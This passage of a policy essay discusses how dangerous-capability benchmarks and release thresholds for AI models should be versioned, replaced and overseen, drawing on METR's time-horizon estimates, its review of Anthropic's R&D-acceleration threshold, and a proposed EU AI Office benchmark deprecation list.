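The estimate for Opus 4.6 was especially fragile because the model failed so few of the suite's tasks. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut the figure for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspects that this drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Contamination could also explain it, but METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks responsible, and Anthropic said it had not trained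 on them.

A release rule should therefore specify the version of the tasks and of the calculation along with the score, and should state in advance what happens if the score is corrected. One sensible arrangement is for upward corrections to take effect immediately, and for downward corrections to remove safeguards only after someone outside the company has checked them.

Trends are less sensitive to such choices. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. On this evidence, a threshold based on the pace of progress would be more robust than one set in hours, but it could not show whether a particular model has a particular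 dangerous capability.

### A threshold that names no test

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold of this kind. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a model's developers reach the threshold when overall progress in capabilities is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

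Retiring one benchmark can't disable this threshold, which is an advantage over a rule that names a test, but someone still has to measure progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. A small change in the benchmarks behind the index could raise the figure above 2. Changing them therefore needs the same procedure as replacing a single test, with an overlap period and a public record of which benchmarks were added and removed.

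### Who should decide

The developer knows its tests best and can run them on models that nobody else has. It also benefits if a test with bad results is retired. An outside body has less to gain, but it may not have enough information to judge whether to replace the test.

METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 shows how far access can help. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic invited METR to check, and METR spent 11 weeks going through internal data. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed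 the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the project, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had crossed it.

Outsiders who rely on the published version have much less evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other AI developers. METR was free to give its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know that evidence was removed but have to trust METR's account of it.

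Changing a test should need less secrecy. To check the change, the public mainly needs the same models' scores on both tests, the old and new thresholds, and the calculation that connects them, none of which reveals how a company trains its models. The developer could be allowed to add a test or lower a danger threshold on its own, but required to get an outside reviewer's agreement before raising a threshold or withdrawing a trigger. The reviewer could then spend its limited time on the changes most likely to serve the developer's interests.

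### A deprecation list from the EU's AI Office

San Joaquin and colleagues propose that the European Union's AI Office keep a public list of dangerous-capability benchmarks that developers should no longer use, in whole or in part. They see a legal basis for this in the EU's AI Act, which gives the European Commission a role in supplementing the benchmarks used to classify the most powerful general-purpose models.

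The office would regularly review the benchmarks that developers use for safety-critical tasks, for example by reading published scores, consulting experts or testing models itself. For each benchmark it listed, it would publish the same kind of notice a benchmark's owner would. It would then notify national authorities. Companies that sell models in the EU would have to update their model cards (documents that describe a model and its test results) by a deadline.

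A board of independent experts would help keep the office accountable. San Joaquin and colleagues illustrate how an appeal might work with a hypothetical university group whose benchmark tests whether models can help someone make controlled chemicals. A safety institute lists the benchmark urgently and tells the group only afterwards. The group appeals and offers to repair it, the institute asks for more data sources and newer compounds, and the list eventually directs users to the improved version.

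This would help with abandoned benchmarks and with companies that refuse to give up a flattering test. But the proposal does not cover release rules that depend on a listed benchmark. In the chemical example, a company whose alarm used that benchmark would have no valid alarm between the urgent listing and the improved version. San Joaquin and colleagues also suggest that authorities could block access to models tested on deprecated benchmarks. This might punish a company for keeping its old test running beside the new one, as it should.

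The office could fix both problems by giving each safety benchmark on its list one of two labels. Under the first, developers could no longer cite a reassuring result but would still have to act on a worrying one. Under the second, they could stop running the test, but the office would grant this label to a company only after the company had published a replacement threshold and the scores behind it.
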